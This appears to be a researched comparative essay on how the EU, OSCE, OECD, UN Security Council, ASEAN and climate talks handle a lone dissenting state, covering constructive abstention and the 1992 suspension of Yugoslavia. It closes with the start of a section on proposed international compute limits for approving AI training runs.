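To measure what the EU gains and loses by requiring unanimity, Fiott and Tercovich studied four cases: the Hong Kong statement, the Belarus sanctions, the Kosovo mission and the sanctions on Russia from February to October 2022. They asked how fast the EU acted in each case, how effective and united it was, and how well it resisted foreign influence. They then imagined how each case would have gone under qualified majority voting.

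The study drew on official documents, academic research and 20 interviews (19 according to its methods section), with a workshop of 13 experts in January 2023 to test the findings. Its imagined outcomes are judgements that nobody can check. Almost all the interviewees worked for EU institutions or research institutes, so the study is better evidence of how people in Brussels see vetoes than of why national governments cast them.

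The authors reach no general verdict for or against unanimity. A veto, or the threat of one, mainly delays EU action, but unanimity brings every government into a measure, so it applies as widely as possible. For example, all 27 governments agreed to eight packages of sanctions on Russia in under eight months. Majority voting would have allowed the EU to issue the Hong Kong statement and would have sped up the Belarus sanctions, but the authors think it would have put EU unity in doubt. They also expect governments to keep linking unrelated issues whatever the voting rule.

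Governments with concerns about the sanctions on Russia negotiated over the terms instead of standing aside. Nine countries, including Germany, Hungary and Slovakia, asked for flexibility because they depended on Russian energy. Belgium, Bulgaria, France and Italy objected to measures affecting goods such as diamonds, steel or nuclear energy. Their power to refuse presumably helped, since the others had to listen. A government that announces early that it will abstain gives up most of that influence over the text.

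A 2023 paper concluded that governments were increasingly likely to abstain, constructively or otherwise, to avoid a veto. Abstentions did continue, but so did vetoes, which came from one of the governments that had abstained.

### The letter of September 2026

By the summer of 2026 Orbán had lost power, and Germany saw an opportunity. On 1 September Euronews reported the letter to Kaja Kallas from eleven governments: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden. Euractiv, which had seen a draft, described a German campaign for more abstentions and a more creative reading of the treaties. Germany wanted Kallas to have the letter before foreign ministers met in Wicklow, Ireland, that week.

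The letter lists five principles which, according to its signatories, already exist in EU law. EUalive gives them as follows:

- Governments should cooperate sincerely and show solidarity.
- They should make more use of constructive abstention in place of the veto.
- They should not link foreign-policy decisions to unrelated issues.
- They should explore the treaty's options for moving to majority voting.
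- A government that tries to block such a move should have to justify itself with "substantiated vital reasons".

The draft also asked governments to raise their concerns early enough to leave time for consultation and compromise.

Austria is the only one of the eleven signatories known to have used constructive abstention. The other known users, Cyprus, Hungary, Ireland and Malta, did not sign. Most of the signatories therefore had no record of doing what they recommended to other governments. France had even acted on its own initiative to block an EU statement condemning an offensive by the Libyan general Khalifa Haftar.

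The proposal would suit some past vetoes better than others. Hungary could have abstained on the payments for Ukraine instead of blocking them, and the principle against linking issues applies exactly to what Cyprus did over Belarus. But governments that used their vetoes to bargain already knew they could abstain, and the letter gives them no new reason to do so. Abstaining would still be almost useless to a government that objects to an EU statement.

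The letter also asks only governments that block to give reasons, so a government could go on abstaining without explaining itself, as Hungary did over ammunition.

Many smaller states still see the veto as vital protection, and the Baltic states did not sign the letter. Georgi Gotev, a commentator at EUalive, called the letter's wording modest but its aim unrealistic, because the governments that benefit most from the veto have no incentive to give it up.

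Jan Muś, an analyst of Central and South-Eastern Europe, developed the small states' case a week later in EUalive's *CFSP* (2026). He distinguishes the power to veto from what he calls structural power, the ability to shape the agenda, build coalitions and decide which compromises seem realistic. Rich states with large diplomatic services have more structural power. Every government has a veto, so weakening it makes the differences between states matter more. A country that depends on one energy supplier or one export market may also suffer far more from a decision than the countries that pushed it through.

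Muś thinks constructive abstention is useful when the EU already shares a strategic aim and one government just does not want to take part. That description fits the neutral states and the weapons for Ukraine very well, but it does not cover disputes about the aim itself.

The letter did not quickly change the rules, and Hürriyet Daily News judged any change unlikely in the short term. Orbán's successor, Péter Magyar, also kept Ukraine from advancing towards membership, according to Euractiv. Governments reached a political agreement on the blocked €6.6 billion on 25 September, more than three weeks after the letter became public, but Hungary's change of government probably contributed more to the agreement than the letter did.

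## The OSCE's consensus-minus-one rule

In January 1992 Yugoslavia was breaking up in a war, and its government in Belgrade could still veto any joint position on that war in the CSCE, the OSCE's forerunner. The members' foreign ministers met in Prague on 30 and 31 January and agreed on an exception to consensus. The exception is paragraph 16 of the Prague Document, which appears in the CSCE's *Second Meeting of the Council* (1992).

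The exception also suited a new kind of conflict. Perry (1998), in *The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia*, explains that the main risk in Europe had shifted from wars between states to violence inside them, where the government most likely to object is the one accused. The number of states that could object was also growing fast, because the Prague meeting admitted ten former Soviet republics.

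### Paragraph 16, clause by clause

The paragraph's stated purpose is to safeguard human rights, democracy and the rule of law by peaceful means. It allows "appropriate action" by the Council, made up of foreign ministers, or by the Committee of Senior Officials, which ran the CSCE between the ministers' meetings.

The other members may act "if necessary in the absence of the consent of the State concerned", meaning the state whose conduct the decision is about. "If necessary" implies that they should try to get that state's consent first. Because "State" is singular, every other member can still block the decision.

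The rule can be used only in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations of relevant CSCE commitments", and all three adjectives must apply. Because the violations must be uncorrected, the accused government can, at least on paper, recover its veto by putting things right. The other governments judge for themselves whether a violation is bad enough, since the paragraph does not set up a court or panel to do so.

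"Relevant" is the vaguest word. Given the paragraph's purpose, it could be read as covering only commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments read it more broadly when they first used the rule, applying it to Yugoslavia's part in the war in Bosnia.

The last restriction is that the other states can take only political steps, such as declarations, that apply outside the territory of the state concerned. They can condemn its government or keep it out of meetings, but they cannot use the rule to send observers, police or soldiers into the country.

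The ministers asked a follow-up meeting in Helsinki to consider in more detail how to apply the rule. Andrei Zagorski, an arms control specialist at the Russian Academy of Sciences, writes in *A Contested Consensus Rule* that the request produced no result. The rule is therefore still as short as it was in 1992.

The ministers needed consensus to adopt the Prague Document, so Yugoslavia must have let the rule through.

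### Malta in 1983

Governments had considered going ahead without one member before. In July 1983, Malta was blocking the concluding document of a long CSCE meeting in Madrid, which the other 34 members were ready to accept. According to Zagorski, the 34 considered each issuing their own statement endorsing the text, so that nobody formally broke the consensus rule. Malta compromised in September, so they never had to try this.

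Unlike the Prague rule, the plan did not require anyone to accuse Malta of a violation, and it would not have bound Malta to a text it had not accepted. The other 34 states would each have made the same promises. That works for promises that states can keep on their own, but it would not have helped with a joint decision about Yugoslavia.

Malta had also annoyed the other states ten years earlier, at the CSCE's first ministerial meeting in July 1973, when it wanted special status for some southern Mediterranean states. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reportedly threatened to abandon consensus unless Malta gave way, although Russia is now the most vocal defender of the consensus rule.

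### Yugoslavia loses its veto, then its seat

The Committee of Senior Officials first used the new rule on 12 May 1992, when it condemned Belgrade over the war in Bosnia. The decision, which Perry quotes, repeated the Prague wording about violations. It allowed the other states to act without Yugoslavia's consent only on matters relating to the crisis, and only until 30 June.

The Yugoslav foreign ministry protested the same day. Djoric (1992) passed the protest on to the UN Secretary-General in *Letter dated 13 May 1992 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*. The ministry complained that the CSCE was turning from a place for dialogue into "a forum for accusations and punishment". It also said the decision violated consensus, one of the CSCE's basic principles. Yet it accepted that the other states had complied strictly with the Prague Document, and that because of paragraph 16 Yugoslavia "could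 neither accept it nor prevent its adoption".

In its protest, the ministry also called the decision a compromise after days of hard negotiation over Yugoslavia's future membership, and thanked those who had tried to prevent the country's exclusion. So Yugoslavia apparently had sympathisers who got the decision softened but did not block it.

The softer version lasted less than two months. In July the other states excluded Yugoslavia from the CSCE summit in Helsinki and from all later meetings. Perry dates the exclusion to 10 July, during the summit. Simic, in *The OSCE and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia*, dates it to 8 July and cites a Yugoslav government statement from that day. The earlier date is more likely because the ministers had planned for the summit to open on 9 July.

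It is debatable whether paragraph 16 allowed Yugoslavia's suspension. Simic, who reports the views of Yugoslav analysts, notes that no CSCE document provided for suspension and that critics called the decision legally and politically unfounded. However, keeping a delegation out of a conference room in Helsinki can naturally be read as a "political step" outside Yugoslavia's territory. Still, losing a seat is much more drastic than losing a veto on one subject, and the Prague text mentions only the loss of a veto.

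The other states still expected Yugoslavia, while suspended, to honour all its CSCE commitments and pay its share of the budget, which was 0.55% from 1993. It continued to receive documents and could circulate its own, but it could not attend meetings. This is almost the reverse of constructive abstention, in which a state keeps its seat but does not have to apply the decision.

### The missions in Kosovo, Sandjak and Vojvodina

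In August 1992 the CSCE's Committee of Senior Officials also decided to send observers to Kosovo, Sandjak and Vojvodina, three parts of Serbia with large minorities. The observers were to help prevent violence and restore respect for human rights. Simic describes this as the CSCE's first long-term mission. Perry treats it as three missions and dates their arrival to September.

Consensus-minus-one only allows action outside the territory of the state concerned, so the mission needed Belgrade's permission. Belgrade, although already suspended, gave permission and signed a memorandum on the mission's work on 28 October 1992. The two sides renewed the mandate once.

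The Yugoslav government ended the mission in 1993. Simic says it did so because the other states had not lifted Yugoslavia's suspension. The mission must have closed by that summer, because Perry mentions letters from then in which its return was already the basic condition for readmitting Yugoslavia.

Yugoslav negotiators still linked the missions to the suspension five years later, which suggests that the link was more than a convenient excuse, though Belgrade may have had other reasons for wanting foreign observers out of Kosovo. In July 1998, with fighting under way in Kosovo, OSCE officials told the negotiators that the missions had to return before the suspension could end. The Yugoslavs replied that the suspension had to end first. At a second round in Warsaw on 4 August, they proposed doing both at the same time, but the OSCE refused. It also wanted Yugoslavia to accept a visit from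 its envoy, Felipe González, and to apply for membership like a new state.

The other states could use the rule to take away Yugoslavia's seat, but they could not use it to keep observers in Kosovo, because Yugoslavia controlled the territory. Once they had taken the seat, Belgrade could demand it back in exchange for accepting the observers.

The OSCE returned to Kosovo before the suspension ended. In October 1998 the American envoy Richard Holbrooke and the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, agreed that the OSCE would oversee 2,000 unarmed verifiers there. The agreement did not settle Yugoslavia's status in the organisation. Cooperation was therefore still possible during the suspension, but the OSCE needed Milošević's consent, and somebody outside the organisation had to negotiate it.

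### The empty chair

The other participating States had promised to review Yugoslavia's suspension by 13 October 1992. According to the OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State*, Yugoslavia returned on 7 November 2000, more than eight years after it was suspended.

Writing in 1998, Perry sets out the arguments governments were having about consensus-minus-one. She warns that few of these arguments appear on the record, because the OSCE's weekly council makes statements only by consensus and had never formally debated the rule.

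Supporters of the suspension argued that:

- Belgrade was still violating its commitments, now in Kosovo, and the suspension was meant to change its behaviour.
- Readmitting it without any improvement would tell other members that they need not take their commitments seriously.
- A readmitted Yugoslavia could use its veto to obstruct OSCE work in the region.

Opponents of the suspension thought it was pointless to criticise Yugoslavia in its absence, and that the OSCE needed a Yugoslav representative in the room if it wanted to influence Belgrade. They added that politics in the region had changed since 1992, so lifting the suspension would not mean admitting that it had been a mistake. Russia, a traditional ally of Yugoslavia, generally favoured letting it return.

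Perry also describes a case for leaving the suspension in place without discussing it, because a formal debate might well end without consensus and show Belgrade how divided the other states were.

The record does not support the claim about changing behaviour. The war in Bosnia continued after the suspension, and the Kosovo conflict broke out during it. Perry found that the suspension had no direct effect on Yugoslavia's standing in other organisations, and the sanctions against Yugoslavia came from separate decisions. The argument about Yugoslavia's veto is stronger, because a government at war with part of its own population would surely have used it.

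The voting rule also helped prolong the suspension. Readmitting a state takes consensus, so a single government could keep Yugoslavia out, even though suspending it had required every other government's agreement. Simic reports that people in Belgrade expected Albania or one of the former Yugoslav republics to object. The republics had each applied to join as new states, and they thought Yugoslavia should do the same instead of inheriting the old federation's seat.

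### One case, or several

The officials adopted declarations under the rule on 12 and 20 May, before the exclusion in July, so the usual claim that the rule was used only once is a simplification.

Simic writes that the CSCE had already used consensus-minus-one to admit Slovenia, Croatia and Bosnia between February and April 1992, without Yugoslavia's agreement. That would be a surprising use of paragraph 16, which concerns gross violations and does not mention new members. Yugoslavia's protest of 12 May also described the violation of consensus as happening "now", which would be odd if it had already happened three times that spring. Perhaps Yugoslavia complained about the admissions but never formally objected. Nobody has claimed that the rule has been used since 1992.

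### Why nobody has used it against Russia

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the later case most likely to meet the Prague test. The violation was open and enormous, and Russia has not corrected it. The decision against Yugoslavia is a precedent for applying the rule to a war in a neighbouring state.

Within five days of the invasion, people were discussing whether to suspend Russia. SHR Monitor's *Consensus minus one principle*, a page that collects articles on the rule, lists "Suspend Russia from the OSCE? Think twice" from 1 March 2022 and another article, on options for dealing with Russia, from that May.

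The main obstacle to using the rule against Russia is Belarus, which let Russian troops invade from its territory and would almost certainly object. The other states could try to remove Belarus's veto first by finding Belarus in gross violation as well. But that decision would exclude only Belarus's objection, so Russia could block it. The rule therefore can't be used against two accused governments that protect each other, however strong the case against each of them.

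Yugoslavia's sympathisers negotiated over the wording, but none was willing to block the decision. The 1992 case therefore seems a poor guide to how the rule would work against a powerful state.

Some people would not want to suspend Russia even if they could. In *Consensus or Collapse?*, a Stimson Center policy brief, Kantaria (2026) recommends making the OSCE's procedures more flexible rather than excluding members, because the organization's value lies in being a place where they talk. This is much like the empty-chair argument, and it is stronger for Russia than it was for Yugoslavia because the OSCE is one of the few forums where Russia still sits with Ukraine and Ukraine's Western allies.

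### Procedures that need less than consensus

Another of the OSCE's ways to act over a state's objection is called consensus-minus-two. If two members are in a dispute, the ministers can instruct them to seek conciliation even if both object. The ministers need not find that either state has done anything wrong, and the two states only have to try to settle. The OSCE says ministers have never used the rule.

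The Moscow Mechanism, which dates from 1991, has been used more often. A state worried about human rights in another member can request a mission of rapporteurs to investigate and report. If at least five other states support the request, the mission goes ahead without the agreement of the state under investigation.

*The Consensus Rule*, the US Helsinki Commission's brief, says that such missions do not bypass consensus. Every member agreed to them in advance when it accepted the document that created the mechanism. In practice, an accused state also cannot stop an investigation by finding an ally, as it could under paragraph 16, because six governments are enough to start one.

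It can still refuse to cooperate, however. Turkmenistan did so in 2002 and Belarus in 2011.

Zagorski describes two similar procedures from the same period, both named after cities. The table compares all five.

| Procedure | Whose support it needs | What follows | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus-minus-one | Every state except the one accused | Political declarations or steps outside its territory | Against Yugoslavia in 1992 |
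| Consensus-minus-two | Every state except the two in dispute | An instruction to seek conciliation | Never |
| Moscow Mechanism | The requesting state and at least five others | An investigation and a report | Often in the early 1990s, less since |
| Berlin Mechanism | At least 12 states | An emergency meeting, which decides by consensus | Hardly at all since the OSCE's permanent council took over |
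| Vienna Mechanism | One state | Questions and meetings about unusual military activity | Several times over Ukraine in 2014 and 2015 |

The OSCE procedures that need the fewest supporters produce information and discussion, while a decision to condemn or exclude a member requires near-unanimity.

### Would the OSCE be stronger without consensus?

Zagorski used this history to argue that dropping consensus would not by itself make the OSCE stronger. Because the organisation cannot enforce anything, it depends on governments to admit its observers, answer its questions and keep their promises. Outvoting a government does not make it more willing to do so. The Moscow and Vienna mechanisms worked well in the early 1990s, when governments wanted to cooperate, but less well later under the same rules.

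Zagorski asks people who want majority decisions whether outvoted states would have to obey them or help pay for them, and whether the majority could send a mission to a country that did not want one. In his view, the OSCE would no longer be a cooperative organisation if the majority could do this, and he does not see what the majority would gain if it couldn't.

His argument fits the loss of the Kosovo mission well. It is less convincing for decisions that the other states can carry out without the dissenter's cooperation, such as passing a budget or appointing a secretary general.

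In 1994 the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, proposed "approximate consensus", under which a decision would pass with the support of 90% of the members and 90% of the funding. With 57 members, up to five could be overruled if together they paid no more than a tenth of the budget. A later proposal would have allowed qualified majorities for some practical and administrative matters. Switzerland, which chaired the OSCE in 2014, concluded after much discussion that changing the practice of deciding by consensus was unrealistic.

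*The Consensus Rule* also raises the problem of retaliation. Governments would probably keep consensus for the budget and for admitting new members, so a state that lost a majority vote on something else could block the budget in revenge.

Russia has reason to resist because, by Zagorski's count, EU and NATO members and the countries associated with them made up almost 70% of the OSCE. Small states outside any alliance also tend to resist.

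Zagorski would rather give more freedom to the OSCE's semi-independent offices, such as the one that observes elections. Governments appoint the heads of these offices and approve their budgets by consensus, but do not have to approve each thing the offices do. He admits that this would be difficult, since it too would need consensus, and some governments have spent years trying to control the offices more tightly.

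### The OSCE at the end of 2026

The need for consensus has recently stopped the OSCE from doing routine things such as approving a budget. From 2021 it ran on monthly emergency allowances instead, which made long-term planning difficult. Kantaria reports that members agreed on a budget in March 2026, but she points out that a single state can still block the next budget.

The next crisis was about who would chair the organisation. Switzerland's year as chair ends on 31 December 2026, and by the autumn the members had not chosen a successor. In November the Swiss proposed choosing the chairs for the next three years at once. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Austria and Norway offered to serve, according to La Télé's *Conseil ministériel de l’OSCE* (2026). The Swiss government said a large majority of members supported its plan.

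A large majority was not enough for ministers to agree on the OSCE's future chair when they met in Lugano on 3 and 4 December. Noovo Info's *L’OSCE clôt sa conférence annuelle sans accord sur sa future présidence* (2026) reports that the American and Russian foreign ministers did not attend. Some Western states question whether Azerbaijan should chair the OSCE, given its human rights record, and Azerbaijan objects to what it regards as interference, according to Reuters, as cited in 刘's *欧安组织轮值主席国难产 各方分歧难解* (2026) for China's Xinhua news agency.

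Consensus-minus-one cannot be used to choose a chair, because it covers only responses to gross violations, not routine business. If Western doubts about Azerbaijan are helping to hold up the package, then some of the objectors are also states that have not been accused of any violation.

On 29 November Russia's envoy to the OSCE, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said that taking part would become pointless if the organisation gave up consensus for good and began to deprive Russia of its vote. He added that it had not come to that yet. Lenta.ru's *Российский дипломат назвал главное условие работы Москвы в ОБСЕ* (2026) also reports his prediction that the OSCE would then be one more club in which Europeans criticise Russia among themselves, when they already have the EU, NATO and the Council of Europe.

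This is partly a bargaining position, since Russia gains a good deal from a body where it can block decisions, but it also fairly describes what a suspension would do. At Lugano the Russian deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, was gloomier, saying the OSCE would die unless the West changed course. According to RIA Novosti's *В МИД назвали условия для возрождения ОБСЕ* (2026), he thinks it can revive only if it returns to its founding principles and respectful dialogue.

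The talks about the chair were due to continue in Vienna the following week. Alexandre Fasel, the Swiss diplomat who closed the Lugano meeting, warned that without a chair there would be "no more Permanent Council, no more decisions and no more dialogue" (Ziegler 2026, *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country*). If he is right, from 1 January there may be no meeting at which anyone could invoke paragraph 16, even against a state that no other state would defend.

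## Other rules that let a decision pass despite a dissenting state

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the UN Security Council, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the UN climate talks have, like the EU and the OSCE, found ways to go ahead despite a lone objector. They differ widely in how they treat the objector afterwards.

### Abstaining at the OECD

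The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, needs all of them to agree to adopt a decision, unless they unanimously choose another method for a special case. Under Article 6(2) of its 1960 founding convention, an abstention does not invalidate a decision, which then applies to every member except those that abstained.

An OECD member therefore gets the main benefit of constructive abstention by abstaining. It need not make a formal declaration, promise not to obstruct the others or accept that the decision commits the organisation. Article 6 also sets no limit on abstentions, so in theory a few members could adopt a decision that applied only to themselves. The founders could probably accept such a loose rule because much of the OECD's work concerns domestic policy, where a country that stays out seldom hinders the others.

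An OECD decision can leave participating members exposed to harm from a member that opts out. The OECD's *Decision of the Council* on dumping radioactive waste at sea, which followed a recommendation of April 1977, set up a system for governments to consult each other about dumping and monitor it. The system covers only "Participating Countries", the members that take part. A member outside it would escape that scrutiny, but contamination from its waste could still reach the participants' waters. The participants would most need to include the country with the most to gain from opting out.

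### Abstaining in the Security Council

Article 27(3) of the United Nations Charter requires nine votes for any Security Council decision that is not procedural, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The Council has 15 members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Forethought, the permanent members insisted on the veto and everyone else on the supermajority.

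A permanent member that abstains has not concurred, so on a literal reading of the Charter its abstention would block the decision. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, write that the great powers gave this impression when they negotiated the Charter in 1945, although they were still debating it in private. Practice soon established that an abstention does not count as a veto. In April 1946 the Soviet delegate said that voting against a resolution on Spain would block it. He abstained instead, and the resolution passed. In August 1947 the British delegate said he did not want his abstention to count as a veto. The Council's president, from Syria, replied that abstentions were already interpreted that way, and no member challenged him.

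South Africa did challenge it, in the case that led to the International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), usually called the Namibia opinion. The Security Council had asked the Court what legal consequences followed from South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained on it. The Court disagreed, citing the Council's long and uniform practice of not treating such abstentions as vetoes, and added that a member that abstains "does not signify its objection to the approval of what is being proposed".

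This is often wrong about what governments think, since a government may object strongly and still decide that a veto would do it too much harm. But once it abstains, its objection has no legal effect, and Article 25 of the Charter commits it to carry out the Council's decisions like every other UN member. In the same opinion, the Court found by eleven votes to four that UN members had to recognise South Africa's presence in Namibia as illegal and avoid any dealings that implied otherwise. It made no exception for France and the United Kingdom, which had abstained on the resolution that declared the presence illegal.

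The Council can even act without the support of any permanent member. In December 1973 a resolution on a Middle East peace conference passed with ten votes, while four permanent members abstained and China did not take part in the vote. In January 2020 France was the only permanent member to vote for a resolution that kept two border crossings into Syria open for aid.

A state that abstains can explain its vote, but nobody has to reply. China and Russia abstained when the other 13 members of the Security Council adopted resolution 2826 in 2026. The United Nations' *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2026) lists statements by both, followed by further statements from the United States and China. All of these came after the vote, too late to change the decision.

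### When a party to a dispute has to abstain

Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain decisions. In the speech *Maintenance of International Peace and Security*, Liechtenstein's ambassador to the UN explains that this is because a state that seems to act as "judge in its own case" could harm the chances of settling the dispute (Wenaweser, 2026).

The Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, normally needed the agreement of every member at the meeting. But if a state broke the founding treaty, the other members of the Council could expel it from the League without its consent. This rule was close to consensus-minus-one and predated Prague by more than seventy years. The League expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939, after it invaded Finland.

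According to an earlier judgment that the Court's president quoted in the Namibia case, some governments that administered territories for the League occasionally stayed away from a meeting on purpose so that the Council could take a decision they might have felt obliged to vote against. Orbán did much the same in 2023.

The UN rule is narrow. *In Hindsight* (2014), by the research organisation Security Council Report, lists three conditions for it to apply. The decision must not be procedural, it must fall under the parts of the Charter on settling disputes peacefully (Chapter VI and Article 52(3)), and there must be a dispute to which the Council member is a party. Sanctions and military action come under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can still veto such measures against itself.

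Unlike consensus-minus-one, the rule does not require anyone to accuse the state of a gross violation. The state also keeps its seat and can argue its case before the others vote. Wenaweser notes that all the Council's decisions are equally binding, although many resolutions on peaceful settlement only make recommendations and so require little of a state.

States followed the rule fairly often at first. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts eight cases between 1946 and 1951, and cites a scholar who found 16 failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. The first count is higher if each vote is counted separately, since Britain abstained eleven times in 1947 on the Egyptian question alone. India and Pakistan both abstained on their own dispute while serving on the Council in the early 1950s.

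Argentina was the last state to cite the rule as its reason for not voting, in June 1960. The resolution concerned the transfer of Adolf Eichmann, a Nazi fugitive, from Argentina to Israel. In 1980 the United Kingdom did not take part in a vote on Southern Rhodesia, which it was then administering, but it did not mention the rule.

A temporary member loses little by obeying the rule, because its vote cannot block a resolution that already has nine other votes in favour. A permanent member that obeys has to give up its veto in the cases where it most wants to use it.

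In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have declared the coming referendum in Crimea invalid. The draft urged all parties to seek a peaceful resolution of "this dispute", and Sievers and Daws think this wording placed it under Chapter VI (*Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*, 2017). Yet no Council member said Russia had to abstain. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have kept quiet to avoid questions about their own right to vote in future disputes.

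The Namibia opinion gives a state another way to avoid the rule. South Africa had argued that Council members which were parties to its dispute should have abstained. The Court replied that the Council must first determine that a dispute exists and which of its members are parties to it. The Council had put Namibia on its agenda as a "situation", and nobody had proposed treating it as a dispute. States that want a permanent member to abstain would therefore have to persuade the Council to make that determination, and the member would presumably resist.

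The word "party" is unclear too. Council members have discussed whether it covers a state that gives another substantial military or political support. The same question would arise if an AI agreement barred states from judging their own projects.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine revived interest in the rule. The Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in September 2024, calls on states to follow it. According to the United Nations, Liechtenstein's delegate argued in a 2025 General Assembly debate that one of the Security Council's own resolutions on Ukraine implied that Russia was a party to the dispute. Nine speakers from outside the Council called for adherence to the rule at a debate that November, but no Council member did.

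On 27 March 2026 Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft Assembly resolution that would define "party to a dispute", according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). They did not table it during the Assembly's 80th session, according to Gaston's *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (2026). Even if they table it later, the Assembly can only recommend that the Council follow the definition.

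### Going ahead without everyone in ASEAN

ASEAN, which has eleven members, normally decides by consultation and consensus. Article 21 of its charter allows some members to carry out economic commitments before others, under a formula known as ASEAN Minus X. The members must first agree by consensus to use the formula.

The formula mostly helps countries that are not ready, rather than countries that disagree. ASEAN's members differ greatly in wealth, and a poorer government may accept the aim of opening its market to foreign banks, for example, but need more time. It can wait while the others go first. A government that opposes the idea can refuse to let the others use the formula.

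Under a 2003 amendment to ASEAN's agreement on services, two or more members can open a sector to each other without having to offer the same terms to the rest. A country that stays out may therefore put its own firms at a disadvantage, which gives it a reason to join later.

The charter confines the formula to economic commitments, so it could not have helped in July 2012, when Cambodia, then ASEAN's chair, would not accept a joint communiqué that mentioned disputes in the South China Sea. The foreign ministers' meeting ended without a communiqué for the first time in 45 years. As with EU foreign-policy statements, a country could hardly stand aside from a text issued in the whole group's name.

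### Overruled by the chair at the climate talks

The countries in the UN climate talks have never agreed on a voting rule for their main decisions, so they decide by consensus. They have not defined consensus either, so the chair has a lot of discretion in judging whether they have reached it.

At Cancún in December 2010 that person was Patricia Espinosa, Mexico's foreign minister. Bolivia's negotiator, Pablo Solón, openly objected to the package of agreements, arguing that countries' pledges to cut emissions were so weak that the world could warm by 4°C or more. Espinosa answered that consensus did not mean unanimity and did not give one country a veto. She said Bolivia's objection would be noted in the record, and declared the agreements adopted.

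This was not consensus by the CSCE's definition, because Solón had expressed his objection and plainly meant it as an obstacle. Espinosa answered his procedural point but not his claim about 4°C. Bolivia was also objecting to harm caused by other states, so exempting it from the agreements would not have helped. Bolivia said it would take the matter to the International Court of Justice but never brought a case. It stayed in the talks and later joined the 2015 Paris Agreement.

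Russia reacted more forcefully when the same thing happened to it at Doha in December 2012. The chair, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah of Qatar, rushed through decisions that included a second round of targets under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine objected to limits on the use of emission allowances left over from the first round. Russia's delegate complained that the chair had ignored his attempts to speak. Al-Attiyah said the meeting's report would reflect Russia's view, and let the decisions stand.

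The following June, at talks in Bonn, the three countries refused to approve the agenda of the body that handles implementation unless it included a discussion of how the talks take decisions. The others would not agree, and the body lost its whole two-week session. Decision-making then went onto the agenda of the next annual conference, in Warsaw. A country that a chair has overruled can retaliate by holding up the next thing that needs its agreement, and *The Consensus Rule* warns of this kind of retaliation at the OSCE.

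Bolivia could have blocked an agenda too, so Russia's greater power does not fully explain the difference. Having two allies probably helped.

The chairs could overrule these objections partly because the decisions required little of the objectors. Most decisions of the climate conferences are not legally binding, and the new Kyoto targets bound only countries that ratified them. Russia had already refused to take on a target. A chair who overruled objections to impose a burdensome legal duty would surely meet more resistance.

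The practice continues. At the 2024 climate talks in Baku, India complained that the chair had adopted a new climate finance target before letting its delegation speak.

### Seven rules compared

Whether a decision binds a state does not depend on whether the state was free to choose its position. A permanent member of the Security Council that chooses to abstain must still carry out the resolution. Bolivia was overruled at Cancún, yet the agreements required little of it. Choice has more effect on what a state can complain about later. France could hardly say that the Council had ignored its veto over Namibia, because it had not used one, whereas Russia had a grievance to raise in Bonn.

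None of the seven rules requires anyone to answer a dissenting state's reasons, probably because governments answer an objector mainly when they need its agreement, as EU states did when they negotiated exceptions to the sanctions on Russia. ASEAN Minus X is a partial exception, since the countries that want to go first need the consent of those that stay behind. The EU's brake on majority voting goes further and requires the objector to state its reasons, but there too the objector can still block the decision.

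| Rule | Who triggers it? | Does the objection still stop the decision? | Does the decision bind the state? | Must the state pay, or refrain from obstructing? | Does anyone record and answer its reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive abstention (EU) | The dissenting state | No, unless abstentions reach the one-third limit | It need not apply the decision, but accepts that it commits the EU | It must not obstruct; payment depends on the measure | It makes a declaration, with or without reasons; nobody has to answer |
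| Consensus-minus-one (OSCE) | The other states | Not if it comes from the accused state | The others may take only political steps outside its territory | The rule imposes neither duty | The rule makes no provision for this |
| Abstention at the OECD | The dissenting state | No | No | The rule imposes neither duty | The rule makes no provision for this |
| Abstention by a permanent member (Security Council) | The dissenting state | No | Yes | It has the same duties as other UN members | It may explain its vote; nobody has to answer |
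| Party to a dispute (Security Council) | The Charter, once the Council has found that there is a dispute | No, if the state obeys the rule | Yes, unless the Council only makes a recommendation | It has the same duties as other UN members | It may speak in the debate; nobody has to answer |
| ASEAN Minus X | All the members, by consensus | Yes, if the state objects to using the formula | Not until it joins the others | The formula imposes neither duty | The formula makes no provision for this |
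| Consensus declared by the chair (climate talks) | The chair | No | In form yes, but few of the decisions are legally binding | The practice adds no duty | The record notes the objection; nobody has to answer |

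## What states would vote on under proposals for approving AI training

No body of states approves AI training runs today, so such decisions exist only in proposals. Most proposals start with states agreeing on a limit to the computing power that developers may use to train a model. A developer that wants to exceed that limit would need permission first.

### The limit

A training limit usually caps the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or steps of arithmetic, in a training run. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, and computing power is easier to define and measure.

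Their draft treaty sets two thresholds for training compute. Developers may train freely below 10²² FLOP, about a week's work for 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they need approval, and above 10²⁴ the treaty bans training, with a few exceptions. The upper threshold was already low when the draft appeared, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had used about three times as much compute.

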